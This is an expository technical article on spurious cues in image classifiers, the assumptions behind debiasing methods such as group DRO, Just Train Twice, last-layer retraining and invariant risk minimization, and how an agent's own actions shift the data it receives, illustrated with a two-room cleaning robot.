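# Agent-Induced Distribution Shift and the Limits of Classifier Debiasing

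## Spurious cues in classifiers and the data an agent generates

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cow" to a photograph. An agent is a program that takes a series of actions, each of which affects the inputs it receives next. Both learn from examples, and both can come to rely on a pattern that held in those examples but fails elsewhere. Researchers have developed many methods for removing this reliance from classifiers, which they call debiasing, and they evaluate the methods on stored test examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system receives afterwards, and an agent's own behaviour causes part of that difference.

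### A cow on a beach

The usual illustration of a spurious cue is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). In a set of labelled photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network trained on these photographs fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned the simple rule that green landscapes mean cows and beige landscapes mean camels.

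Something close to this happens in practice. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, show what an image tagger from the company ClarifAI returned for three photographs of cows. For a cow in an alpine pasture it gave "Cow" with confidence 0.99. For one of the beach pictures its top five labels included "Water" and "Beach" and no animal at all. Three pictures are an anecdote, so the paper also measures the effect with wildlife cameras, which stand in one place and fire when something passes. A classifier trained at ten locations in the American Southwest got 19% of animal images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at nine new ones. Cropping each image to a box around the animal brought the errors down to 8% and 20%, but the new locations still had more than twice the error of the old ones. (Lighting and camera type also differ between sites, so scenery need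 not account for all of the gap.)

In the cow example, grass is a spurious cue, an input feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it, so the link can fail on other data. Such a cue is not always harmful. People also use context, and a large brown shape in a meadow is probably a cow. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) consider a cue harmful when it triggers the prediction by itself, without the predicted object in the picture.

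*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) attributes a network's reliance on the grass instead of the cow to data collection that over-represents some combinations of features, and to the tendency of training to favour whichever feature is easier to learn. In one of its examples, networks meant to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) makes the background easier to learn in an artificial version of the cow problem. It represents animal and background as lists of numbers and scales the animal's numbers down to a hundredth of their size, so a model that ignores the background needs very large weights to get the answers right. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), newer systems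 that answer questions about images may still rely on the background when the object is absent or ambiguous.

### How a high average hides a failing group

Suppose the collection has 1,000 photographs of cows and 1,000 of camels, and 95% of each show the animal in its usual landscape. A group is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious cue, so there are four groups here. The last column gives the errors of a rule that uses only the background.

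| Group | Training images | Share of data | Error of the background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 950 | 47.5% | 0% |
| Cow on sand | 50 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Camel on grass | 50 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Camel on sand | 950 | 47.5% | 0% |

The rule classifies 1,900 of 2,000 images correctly, an accuracy of 95%, without using any of the animal's pixels. Its worst-group error, the error rate on the group where the model does worst, is 100%.

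Trained networks do something similar but less extreme. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a data set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto land or water, with 95% of landbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A standard image network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. The average can stay high because a group with 56 of 4,795 images lowers it by less than half a percentage point, even with a 40% error rate.

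The same network classified every training image correctly, including the rare ones, so it had fitted those exceptions without learning a rule that works on new ones. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data, average test accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, very close to the result of classifying by background alone.

The training method invites this. Training by average loss, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, picks the parameters θ that make the mean loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

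$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its correct label, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Cows on sand make up 2.5% of the terms in that sum. The worst-group loss replaces the mean over all examples with the largest of the four group means, so a small group counts as much as a big one.

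### What a stored test set can measure

The background rule's accuracy depends on the test distribution, which is how likely each example is to appear when people test or use the model. The rule is 95% accurate if the photographs appear in the same proportions as in training, but only 50% accurate if each group makes up a quarter of the test data.

Nobody needs new photographs to work that out. The density ratio of an example is its probability under the test distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution:

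$$w(x,y) = \frac{p_{\text{test}}(x,y)}{p_{\text{train}}(x,y)}$$

For the balanced test distribution, the density ratio is 0.25/0.025 = 10 for a cow on sand and 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, for a cow on grass. Averaging the stored examples' errors, each weighted by its ratio, estimates the error on the balanced data. The two failing groups each contribute 0.025 × 10 = 0.25, so the estimate is 50%. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of this calculation, which researchers also use for training. Sagawa and colleagues went in the other direction, from a balanced test set to the training distribution. Their Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between backgrounds, so they weighted the group accuracies by the training proportions to get the 97.3%.

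The calculation fails for a cow in snow because the training data contains no snow. Such an example lies outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of examples with probability above zero. The denominator of the ratio is therefore zero, and no weighting of the training examples can make up for the missing ones. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) accordingly treats values that never appear in training separately from values that are merely rare.

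New combinations of familiar features can also fall outside the support. In one version of the dog-breed benchmark by Lynch and colleagues, bulldogs appear in deserts and on beaches in the training images but only on dirt in the test images. In training, only labradors appear on dirt. None of the methods that the researchers tried with a standard 50-layer network got above 70% accuracy on the hardest version of the benchmark.

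All of this assumes that the test distribution does not depend on the model's predictions. The distribution may be unknown or unfavorable, but a stored photograph stays the same whatever label the model gives it.

### Two rooms

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a flat with two rooms, a tiled kitchen and a study with a dark carpet. The state is the robot's situation at a given step, which here is the room it is in. The action is what it does there, either staying or going through the door. A policy, written π, is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s. An episode is one run from start to finish, and the horizon T is its number of steps, say ten. The robot starts each episode in the kitchen. It earns one point for each step in the kitchen and two for each step in the study, which is dirtier, and its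 return is the sum of these points. A rollout is a run of a policy in its environment, as opposed to a test on stored examples.

The state distribution $d^\pi$ records how often each state comes up when the agent follows π:

$$d^\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses this average over time steps, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) still defines it the same way. Here is the average for three policies.

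| Policy | Time in kitchen | Time in study | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| Cross at the first step, then stay | 10% | 90% | 19 |
| Cross with probability 0.1 at each step, never come back | 65% | 35% | 13.5 |

The flat is identical in all three rows. The rooms, the door and the effect of each action are the same, and only the policy differs. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a whole sequence of states and actions as a product that makes this visible:

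$$p_\pi(\tau) = d_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The flat determines the starting distribution $d_0$ and the environment's response P. The policy contributes a factor at every step, so the effects of even a small change to it can compound over a long episode.

Density ratio and support also apply to policies, with a policy's state distribution in place of the test distribution. Suppose an engineer has recordings from the third policy and wants to know about the second. The study has a density ratio of 0.90/0.35, about 2.6, so the recordings contain the study but under-represent it. If the recordings come from the robot that always stays, the study is outside their support. This is easy to see in advance in a two-room flat, but in a realistic environment, as Ross and colleagues observe, nobody can compute the state distribution, and the only way to sample from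 it is to run the policy.

### Setting a variable by hand

An agent also changes things, which labelled photographs never record. An intervention, written do(X), means setting the variable X by hand instead of observing its value. In the cow collection, 50 of the 1,000 pictures with sand show a cow, so the probability of a cow given sand is 5%. If all 2,000 animals were cut out and pasted onto sand, the probability of a cow given do(sand) would be 50%, because half the animals are cows and moving an animal does not change its species. The Waterbirds dataset was made with the same kind of intervention, since each bird's background was chosen by hand.

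In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a variable $X_1$ influences Y, and Y influences $X_2$, each with random noise. In one of their settings, the best linear prediction of Y puts a weight of about 0.91 on $X_2$ and 0.09 on $X_1$, even though $X_2$ is an effect of Y. This prediction works well as long as $X_2$ follows Y. If someone sets $X_2$ to one million, the prediction jumps to roughly 909,000 while Y does not change. A robot that opens a door or switches on a lamp intervenes in the same sense, so a correlation in its old recordings may not hold after it acts.

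### Proxy goals

Agents can also pursue the wrong goal. A proxy goal calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some other situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. When the cheese is there, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" reward the same runs, so those mazes provide no evidence against the corner goal. Mazes with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals, just as images of cows on sand distinguish the animal from its usual background.

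*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin was always at the far right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it missed the coin and continued to the end of the level.

It is tempting to call the right-hand wall a spurious cue and leave it there, but a classifier that reads a cue and a policy that pursues a proxy goal fail differently. The classifier gives a wrong answer about one picture, and the next picture arrives regardless. The policy strings together many competent actions towards the wrong place, and each one helps to decide what it meets next. Its perception may be in perfect order, too: a mouse can recognise cheese and still run to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the difference as one between shortcut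 reward functions and shortcut policies. (They speak of agents that behave "as if" in pursuit of a goal, which is a claim about behaviour and leaves open what the network represents inside.)

Correcting a spurious cue in an agent's classifier can change what the agent sees next. Suppose a cleaning robot stays in the kitchen because its camera software mistakes the study's dark carpet for the top of a staircase, since most dark patches of floor in its training pictures were stairwells. An engineer collects pictures of dark carpets and well-lit stairs, retrains the software, and measures a worst-group error close to zero on stored images. The software no longer makes this mistake, so the robot enters the study and spends nine steps out of ten in a room that none of those images show, among table legs, cables and perhaps a mirror. The test on stored images leaves open whether the repair holds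 once the robot's own actions determine what it sees.

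## What debiasing methods assume about the test data

The engineer who retrained the robot's camera software was counting on two things about the images the robot would receive later. They had to come from the groups in the training collection, such as dark carpets and well-lit stairs, and the images within each group had to look like the collected ones. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, state these conditions exactly. Write y for the label and z for the value of the spurious cue. The share of each pair, p(y, z), may change between training and test, but the distribution of inputs within a pair, p(x | y, z), may not. If $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group g, every permitted test distribution has the form

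$$p_{\text{test}} = \sum_{g} q_g P_g, \qquad q_g \ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The numbers $q_g$ are the mixture. In the cow and camel collection, the training mixture is 47.5%, 2.5%, 2.5% and 47.5%, and the balanced test set has 25% of each group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) also assumes that the training, validation and test sets contain the same groups in different proportions.

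Sun and colleagues attribute a change in the mixture to a hidden common cause, such as which hospital took the X-rays. This is an exogenous shift, meaning one that would occur whichever model were deployed. Debiasing methods differ in which mixtures they prepare a model for, and some try to handle shifts that are not changes in the mixture.

### Reweighting hard or rare examples

The simplest repair gives examples from rare groups more weight in the training loss:

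$$\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

If the weights are the density ratios for the balanced test set (10 for a cow on sand, about 0.53 for a cow on grass), this sum is proportional to the average loss on balanced data. Choosing the weights therefore means choosing one test mixture. A low error on that mixture only loosely limits the error on others. With four equal groups, for example, an average error of 5% can mean an error of 20% in one group and none in the rest.

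When Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds but fell from 66.4% to 64.8% on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction. The drop apparently occurred because training overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Equal sampling requires a group label for every training example, so somebody has to record the background of every bird. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid most of this work in *Just Train Twice*. They train a network on the average loss, stop it early, and collect the training examples it misclassifies into an error set E. They then train a second network on the weighted loss above, with $w_i = \lambda_{\text{up}}$ for the examples in E and $w_i = 1$ for all others.

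Suppose the first network behaves exactly like the background rule on the 2,000 cow and camel photographs. The error set E then consists of the 50 cows on sand and the 50 camels on grass. With $\lambda_{\text{up}} = 19$, each of these groups counts as 950 images, the same as each large group, so the second network trains on a balanced mixture even though nobody labelled the backgrounds. Stopping the first network's training early matters because a network that has memorised the training set makes no errors and leaves E empty.

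Real error sets are messier. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the set, which is still about 16 times their share of the training data. When Liu and colleagues swapped each example in the set for a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Removing the waterbirds on water from the set lowered it by 6 points. The proportions of the groups seem to matter much more than the particular images, which makes Just Train Twice a rough way of choosing a mixture of groups.

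It works well on the standard benchmarks. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the cue is gender.

Those figures depend on a validation set, a held-out collection used to choose settings such as $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ and the stopping time. Liu and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation examples with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, the method's worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than that of ordinary training with settings chosen for the worst group. So the engineer's knowledge of the test groups enters through the validation set. This set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, though halving that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

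### Minimizing the largest group loss

An engineer who does not know the test mixture can prepare for the worst one. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimizes the largest of the group losses:

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta;x,y)\right]$$

The guarantee takes one line to prove. The loss on a mixture q is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term:

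$$\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

Test error equals worst-group error when the whole test set comes from the worst group. If a model misclassifies 20% of cows on sand, 15% of camels on grass and 5% of each large group, its error is 5.6% on the training mixture and 11.25% on the balanced one. Its error cannot exceed 20% on any mixture of these groups.

The bound does not cover a cow in snow. The model could have zero error on all four groups and still misclassify every such picture, because no choice of q puts snow into the test set. The bound also does not cover changes within a group. If all the sandy photographs were taken at noon, a cow on sand at dusk has a familiar label and cue, but it does not come from the $P_g$ in the bound.

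Within these limits, the bound holds for every q, including one that depends on the model, as when people stop using a service that treats them badly. The content of each group, however, must not depend on the model.

To train such a model, Sagawa and colleagues keep a running weight for each group. Each step draws an example from one group, raises that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high loss thus gain influence until their loss comes down. Fixed weights cannot always achieve the same result when the loss has several local minima, as it does for neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct such a case with two examples, in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6 while every fixed weighting ends at 1.0.

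The bound concerns the true group losses, but training can only measure losses on training examples, and a large network can fit all of those. With ordinary settings on CelebA, both group DRO and average-loss training classified practically every training image correctly, even in the worst group, yet worst-group test accuracy was 41.1% for both. When every training loss is close to zero, group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues then raised the penalty on large network weights a thousandfold, which kept the network from memorising the training set. Group DRO then reached 86.7% test accuracy on the worst group, against 37.8% for average-loss training. On Waterbirds they also added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size, because networks overfit small groups more. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

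A related method doesn't use group labels in its objective. It minimizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the training examples. This limits the loss on any group that makes up at least α of the data. With α = 0.025, the method would train on the 50 images in the cow collection that currently have the highest loss. The guarantee covers more than group DRO's, but Liu and colleagues measured worse results, 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. The hardest examples kept changing during training, and waterbirds on land made up between 1% and 10% of them, compared with 19% of the fixed error set in Just Train Twice.

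### Retraining the last layer

Reweighting and group DRO both train the whole network with the spurious cue in mind. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that this is often unnecessary. An image classifier consists of a feature extractor φ, which turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which weighs those numbers to produce a label. Their method, deep feature reweighting, takes a network trained on the average loss, throws away the last layer and fits a new one on a small held-out set with equally many examples from each group:

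$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}\ell\big(w^\top\phi(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

The test distribution enters through the balanced set $\hat D$. The penalty $\|w\|_1$ pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. Only $w$ changes, so if $\varphi$ does not record what distinguishes the animals, no choice of $w$ can recover it.

Networks trained on Waterbirds learn the features needed to recognise the birds. A network trained on the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background improved from 38.4% to 94%. The last layers of both networks had put too much weight on the backgrounds.

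Kirichenko and colleagues also found cases where this fails. They joined an easy picture, a handwritten 0 or 1, to a harder one that determined the label. When the easy half matched the label in every training example, the networks had 0% accuracy on the groups where the halves disagreed. A new last layer could still recover most of the lost accuracy when the harder half was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a photograph of a car or truck, recovery was good only if the training data included some examples where the halves disagreed.

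Retraining can also leave a spurious cue partly in place. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the collection had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for validation and testing.

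| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

This is a success by the usual measure, because accuracy on the group that had been worst rose by 21 points. But accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell by almost 17 points, making that group the new worst. Accuracy still differs a good deal between benign lesions with and without a patch, though the two sets of lesions may also differ in other ways.

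Le and colleagues then looked at which parts of the image activated individual units in the feature extractor. Some units responded to the lesion and others to patches or image borders, and retraining set the weights of many of the patch and border units to zero. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining kept some of these units. The last layer can only scale a unit as a whole, so removing one would also remove its response to the lesion. The evidence comes from a single medical data set and relies on activation maps, whose accuracy the researchers themselves question. Still, the finding explains how worst-group accuracy can rise while the patch continues to influence the answer.

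### Invariance across environments

All the methods described so far need someone to name the cue, at least for a validation set. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) replaces group labels with environments, which are batches of data collected under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of one country where 80% of the cow pictures show pasture and another where 90% do. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries while the look of a cow does not, and IRM tries to detect this difference.

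Minimizing the largest error over environments would not detect it. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' errors, so it can rely on any correlation that all of them share. In their example with $X_1$, Y and $X_2$, the weight on $X_2$ is σ²/(σ²+1), where σ² is the environment's noise level. This weight is 0.91 at σ² = 10 and 0.95 at σ² = 20, so no weighted average of the two environments would set it near zero. When predicting from $X_1$ alone, the best weight is 1 in both environments.

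IRM looks for a representation Φ with that property. The same classifier w on top of Φ must be the best one in every training environment e, where $R^e$ is the average loss in that environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Each constraint is an optimization problem of its own, which is too expensive for a neural network. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

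$$\min_\Phi\sum_e R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\left\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\right\|^2$$

The penalty is zero when multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the loss in any environment.

If the method finds the true invariance, the guarantee extends beyond mixtures of the training data to every environment that someone could create by intervening on variables other than Y, even by setting $X_2$ to one million. This holds as long as the average value of Y still depends on its causes in the same way and the noise in Y stays within a finite range.

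The method assumes that the cue varies between training environments by more than chance, so two random halves of one data set are useless. For the linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues prove the result for roughly d − r + d/r environments that differ in sufficiently independent ways, where d is the number of inputs and r is the rank of the representation (how many independent quantities it keeps). With ten inputs and rank five, that is seven environments. They had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models, although two environments were often enough in their experiments.

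Their best-known experiment colours handwritten digits red or green. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces this to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, so that the solutions can be calculated exactly. Average-loss training follows the colour and gets 90% of test cases wrong, while IRM follows the digit and does as well in the test environment as in training.

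A small change to the numbers reverses this result. Kamath and colleagues lower the label noise to 10% and let colour agree with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. The table gives the squared loss of each predictor.

| Predictor | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test, colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
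| IRM, exact form | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, with w restricted to a single number | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The restricted form, which the practical penalty approximates, does worse than not attempting invariance at all. It checks only whether rescaling the predictions would help, and some predictors that rely on colour pass that check in both environments. Adding more training environments does not fix this.

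In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) show that in their linear model, the exact form of IRM succeeds when there are more environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features, and otherwise relies on those features. If the background of a photograph takes 100 numbers to describe, the engineer needs at least 101 countries. In the nonlinear case, they construct a predictor that almost satisfies the penalised objective and agrees with the invariant predictor on nearly all training data, but behaves like an average-loss model when the test environment is far enough from the training ones. If the correlation is reversed in that test environment, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. This is a serious objection because IRM was meant for distant environments, but the result shows only that a bad solution exists, not how often training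 finds it.

Someone also has to record which environment each example came from. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes an extension called ZIN that learns how to divide the data into environments from auxiliary information about each example. This removes the need to label environments by hand, but the data must still contain the variation.

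### Benchmark results from 2019 to 2024

The usual comparisons predate 2025 and use old image and text networks. They are best read as a history of what each method achieved on data that suited it. Ghaznavi and colleagues collected the worst-group accuracies in the table, partly from earlier papers. UrbanCars is a set of car images with a second, unlabeled spurious cue. Their own method, EVaLS, retrains the last layer on the held-out examples with the highest and lowest losses and tunes its settings on automatically inferred environments.

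| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | None | 66.4% | 47.4% | 64.8% | 18.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 73.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation, also for fitting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 79.6% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% | Not applicable | 82.1% |

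Small differences between rows mean little. The average-loss result on Waterbirds is 60.0% in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% in Kirichenko and colleagues' paper, which used the same type of network with different tuning. The top two methods on that data set differ by only 1.5 points.

In the UrbanCars column, group DRO has the most group labels but the lowest score of the four debiasing methods. Ghaznavi and colleagues examined this with an artificial data set in which the lower half of each image carries two spurious cues, its colour and whether it shows a digit or a piece of clothing. When colour agreed with the class label 95% of the time in training, last-layer retraining with labels for only the digit-or-clothing cue had a worst-group accuracy 34.55% lower than with labels for both cues. Each group defined by one cue contains a mix of colours. When that mix changes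 at test time, $P_g$ changes too, which violates the condition that the contents of a group stay fixed.

Methods that infer the cue from a first network's mistakes have a different weakness. They assume that the cue caused those mistakes, and Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Debiasing* that this is true mainly of benchmarks. In Waterbirds, every image's background points to one label or the other. By the researchers' measure, only 8% of the examples in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, have a cue value that clearly shifts the odds of the label. The figure is 15% in COMPAS, a data set of risk scores for criminal defendants.

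Learning from Failure, a debiasing method from 2020, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the one being debiased, and gives more weight to examples that are harder for the first than for the second. If most examples carry no spurious cue, the biased network learns the real task from them and gets them right, so they receive little weight in training the second network. Kuang and colleagues tested this on coloured digits.

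| Training data | Average loss | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong cue in every example | 53.4% | 64.6% |
| Weak cue in few examples | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| No spurious cue | 94.1% | 70.2% |

These are average accuracies on balanced test data. The method gains 11 points on the data it was designed for but loses 24 when there is no bias to correct. Kuang and colleagues recover most of the loss by shuffling patches of each image before passing it to the biased network, so that the network can learn the image's colour but little about its shape.

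Just Train Twice belongs to the same class of methods, and the evidence on it is mixed. Kuang and colleagues measured its worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI at 73.0%, almost the same as Liu and colleagues had found. But their baseline, a network trained to minimize average loss, reached 76.4%, while Liu and colleagues' reached 67.9%. Whether Just Train Twice improved on the baseline therefore depended on how well the researchers had trained it.

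### Which test distributions each family covers

Preparing for a bad mixture costs accuracy when the actual one is mild, as the lower averages of most debiased models show. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the new mixture from unlabelled test inputs and correct the model's probabilities with it:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y,z\mid x)\;\propto\;\frac{p_{\text{train}}(y,z\mid x)}{p_{\text{train}}(y,z)}\;p_{\text{test}}(y,z)$$

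Suppose a network trained on the cow collection assigns a blurry animal on sand a 30% probability of being a cow and 70% of being a camel. In the training data, cows on sand made up 2.5% of the images and camels on sand 47.5%. If the two groups are equally common in the new data, the corrected odds are 0.30/0.025 to 0.70/0.475, which makes the probability of a cow 89%. On coloured digits and chest X-rays, models adapted in this way did better than invariant ones when the cue was strongly informative in either direction. The correction requires a sample from the test distribution, and the group proportions must not change between sampling and prediction.

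The four families leave that choice to different parties. In the table, "covers" means that the method's own argument applies, if its training succeeds.

| Family | Test distributions it covers | Who is assumed to choose among them |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, including Just Train Twice | One mixture of the training groups, fixed by the weights | The engineer, before deployment, through the weights and the validation set |
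| Group DRO | Every mixture of the training groups, with the contents of each group unchanged | An imagined opponent who sees the finished model and picks the worst mixture |
| Last-layer retraining | The mixture in the retraining set, normally equal shares, if the network has already learned the needed features | The engineer who assembles the retraining set |
| Invariant risk minimization | Every environment in which the label depends on its causes as before, if the training environments varied the cue enough | Nature or an outside experimenter, who may set any variable except the label |

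## How an agent's actions break those assumptions

In all four families, something other than the model determines the test distribution. In the usual notation, too, that distribution doesn't depend on the model. Liu and colleagues write the test data as draws from P(X, Y | E = e_t), where e_t is the target domain. The cleaning robot doesn't fit this assumption, because its new camera software is why it now receives images of the study.

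An agent-induced shift is a change in the visited states that the agent's own actions cause. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, call a change in an algorithm's inputs "auto-induced" when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. Their contrasting example is a crash-prediction program trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, since the program did not cause the snow. *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows* (2023) calls a population's changes "endogenous" when they are responses to an algorithm and "exogenous" when they have other causes.

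### Swapping the policy and the environment

An engineer can separate agent-induced from exogenous shift by changing either the policy or the environment while holding the other fixed. Running the new policy in the old environment isolates the change in visited states caused by the agent, and running the old policy in the new environment isolates the change caused by the world.

Suppose someone now shuts the study door in the two-room flat for the whole episode on half the days. The robot's old policy always stays in the kitchen, and its new policy tries to enter the study at the first step. The table gives the share of time the robot spends in the study.

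| Policy | Door always open | Door shut on half of the days |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0% | 0% |
| Cross at the first step, then stay | 90% | 45% |

Write $d^{\pi}_{E}$ for the state distribution of policy π in environment E, with primes for the new policy and the new environment. The total change splits into two parts:

$$d^{\pi'}_{E'}-d^{\pi}_{E}=\underbrace{\left(d^{\pi'}_{E}-d^{\pi}_{E}\right)}_{\text{agent-induced}}+\underbrace{\left(d^{\pi'}_{E'}-d^{\pi'}_{E}\right)}_{\text{exogenous}}$$

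Time in the study rises by 45 points in total, and there are two correct ways to split this change, depending on whether the policy or the environment changes first. This formula changes the policy first, so the new policy contributes +90 and the door contributes −45. If the environment changes first, the door contributes nothing, because a robot that never tries to leave the kitchen never reaches it, and the policy contributes +45.

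Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) faced the same problem in *Why did the distribution change?* when they tried to explain changes in quantities such as a retailer's stock levels. They replaced the old mechanisms with the new ones one at a time and averaged each mechanism's contribution over every possible order, which gives its Shapley value. In the flat, this value is +67.5 points for the policy and −22.5 for the door. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of an order, but no experiment in the flat would show a change of −22.5 points, so the four cells of the table are more informative. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same averaging to a model's performance instead of its data. Many shifts leave performance unchanged, and some improve it.

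Order doesn't matter if the engineer compares whole sequences of states and actions. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that the old policy picks the action taken at step t, and $P_t$ the probability that the old environment responds with the state that follows, with primes again for the new ones. With the same starting distribution, the ratio of the two probabilities of a sequence is a product of policy factors and environment factors:

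$$\frac{p_{\pi',E'}(\tau)}{p_{\pi,E}(\tau)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi'_t}{\pi_t}\cdot\frac{P'_t}{P_t}$$

*Mitigating Distribution Shift in Model-based Offline RL via Shifts-aware Reward Learning* (2024) calls the two kinds of discrepancy policy shift and model bias. In that paper, the second environment is an imperfect learned model of the first rather than a changed world. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The average of this sum over the new sequences is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It has one part for the policy and one for the environment, but each part depends on both changes because it is an average over the states that the new policy visits in the new environment. The divergence is infinite whenever the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, such as crossing to the study.

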